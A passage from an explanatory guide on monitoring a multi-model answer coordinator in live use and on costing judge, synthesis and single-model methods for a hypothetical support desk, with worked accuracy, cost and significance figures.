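The simulated customer is another source of error in tests of conversational systems. Yang and Shi found no team that beat the single agent, but when they had a different model play the customer, one team scored 10 points higher than the single agent.

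### Checking the coordinator in live use

A pilot covers one set of questions, models and prices, all of which change. For each live question, the system should save every candidate answer with the model's exact version, the judge's scores or notes, the final answer, the tokens used and the time taken. The log will then usually include the best model's own answer, so a reviewer can count the coordinator's fixes and breaks without paying for new calls.

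Live questions have no answer key, so the system can treat a question as disputed when the candidates give different answers or recommend different actions. Reviewers should spend most of their time on a random sample of disputed questions, where the coordinator's choice matters most. They should also check a smaller sample of questions on which the candidates agree, because the models may share a mistake.

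The two samples need weighting by their share of all questions. Suppose 30 percent of questions are disputed, and reviewers find 105 of 150 disputed answers right and 47 of 50 undisputed ones. Overall accuracy is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 94 = 86.8 percent. Pooling the samples without weighting would give 76 percent and cause a false alarm.

The designer should repeat the pilot whenever a model, prompt or judge changes, and every few months in any case, because users start asking different things. If only prices change, the designer can recalculate the cost of every method from the saved token counts, without generating new answers.

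### From pilot to decision at a support desk

Suppose a company's support desk answers 20,000 written questions a month and wants each reply within a minute. Each wrong reply leads to a second contact that takes 12 minutes of staff time, or $6 at $30 an hour. The designer collects 1,200 past questions with known solutions, uses 400 to choose a method, and keeps 800 for the final test. Staff grade the replies without knowing which method wrote them.

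Three models answer 80, 76 and 74 percent of the first 400 questions correctly, and at least one of them is right on 91 percent. Perfect selection could therefore be 11 points more accurate than the best model. The three candidates cost 10 cents in total. A judge adds 5 cents, and a model that writes a new reply adds 14. The last column adds the expected cost of wrong replies, at $6 each, to the price of the calls.

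| Method | Right | Calls, per question | 95% of replies within | Total, per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, one reply | 80.0% | 4¢ | 12 s | $1.24 |
| Best model, five replies, closest to the average | 81.5% | 20¢ | 15 s | $1.31 |
| Best model, larger reasoning budget | 83.5% | 10¢ | 30 s | $1.09 |
| Best model, largest reasoning budget | 84.0% | 16¢ | 50 s | $1.12 |
| Judge picks from three models | 86.0% | 15¢ | 35 s | $0.99 |
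| New reply written from three models | 86.5% | 24¢ | 70 s | $1.05 |

The judge's pick has the lowest total cost. It also beats the largest reasoning budget, which costs slightly more, so extra spending alone doesn't explain its lead. Synthesis gets two more questions right out of 400, but it costs 9 cents more per question and would have to get at least six more right to be worth the money. It is too slow anyway.

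The final test compares the judge's pick with the cheapest alternative, the best model with the larger reasoning budget. Of the 800 unused questions, 52 are answered correctly only by the judge's pick and 32 only by the alternative. The judge's pick therefore gains 2.5 percentage points (*p* ≈ 0.04, 95 percent interval 0.3 to 4.7).

Each point of accuracy saves 6 cents per question, and the judge's pick costs 5 cents more than the rival, so it needs a gain of at least 0.8 points to pay for itself. The interval includes smaller gains, so the test doesn't establish whether the judge's pick pays for itself, even though the result is statistically significant. The expected accuracy gain saves 15 cents per question, which leaves 10 cents after the extra cost, or $2,000 a month. The interval runs from a loss of about $640 a month to a saving of about $4,640.

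Monitoring also costs about $400 a month if staff review 200 questions in that time and spend two minutes grading each reply, both the chosen one and the rival's. That leaves an expected saving of about $1,600 a month. The pilot cost roughly $2,700, which covered 4,400 gradings at a minute each and about $480 in model calls. The desk should recover that in less than two months.

The designer chooses the judge, because the likely saving is much larger than the possible loss and the monthly reviews will show if the estimate was wrong. This choice covers only single written replies. A service that holds whole conversations would need its own pilot, because Yang and Shi's team did so badly at them. The choice also depends on the current models. If a new version of the best model cut the judge's advantage to half a point, that would be worth 3 cents per question, less than the 5 cents the judge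 costs, and the desk should go back to one model.
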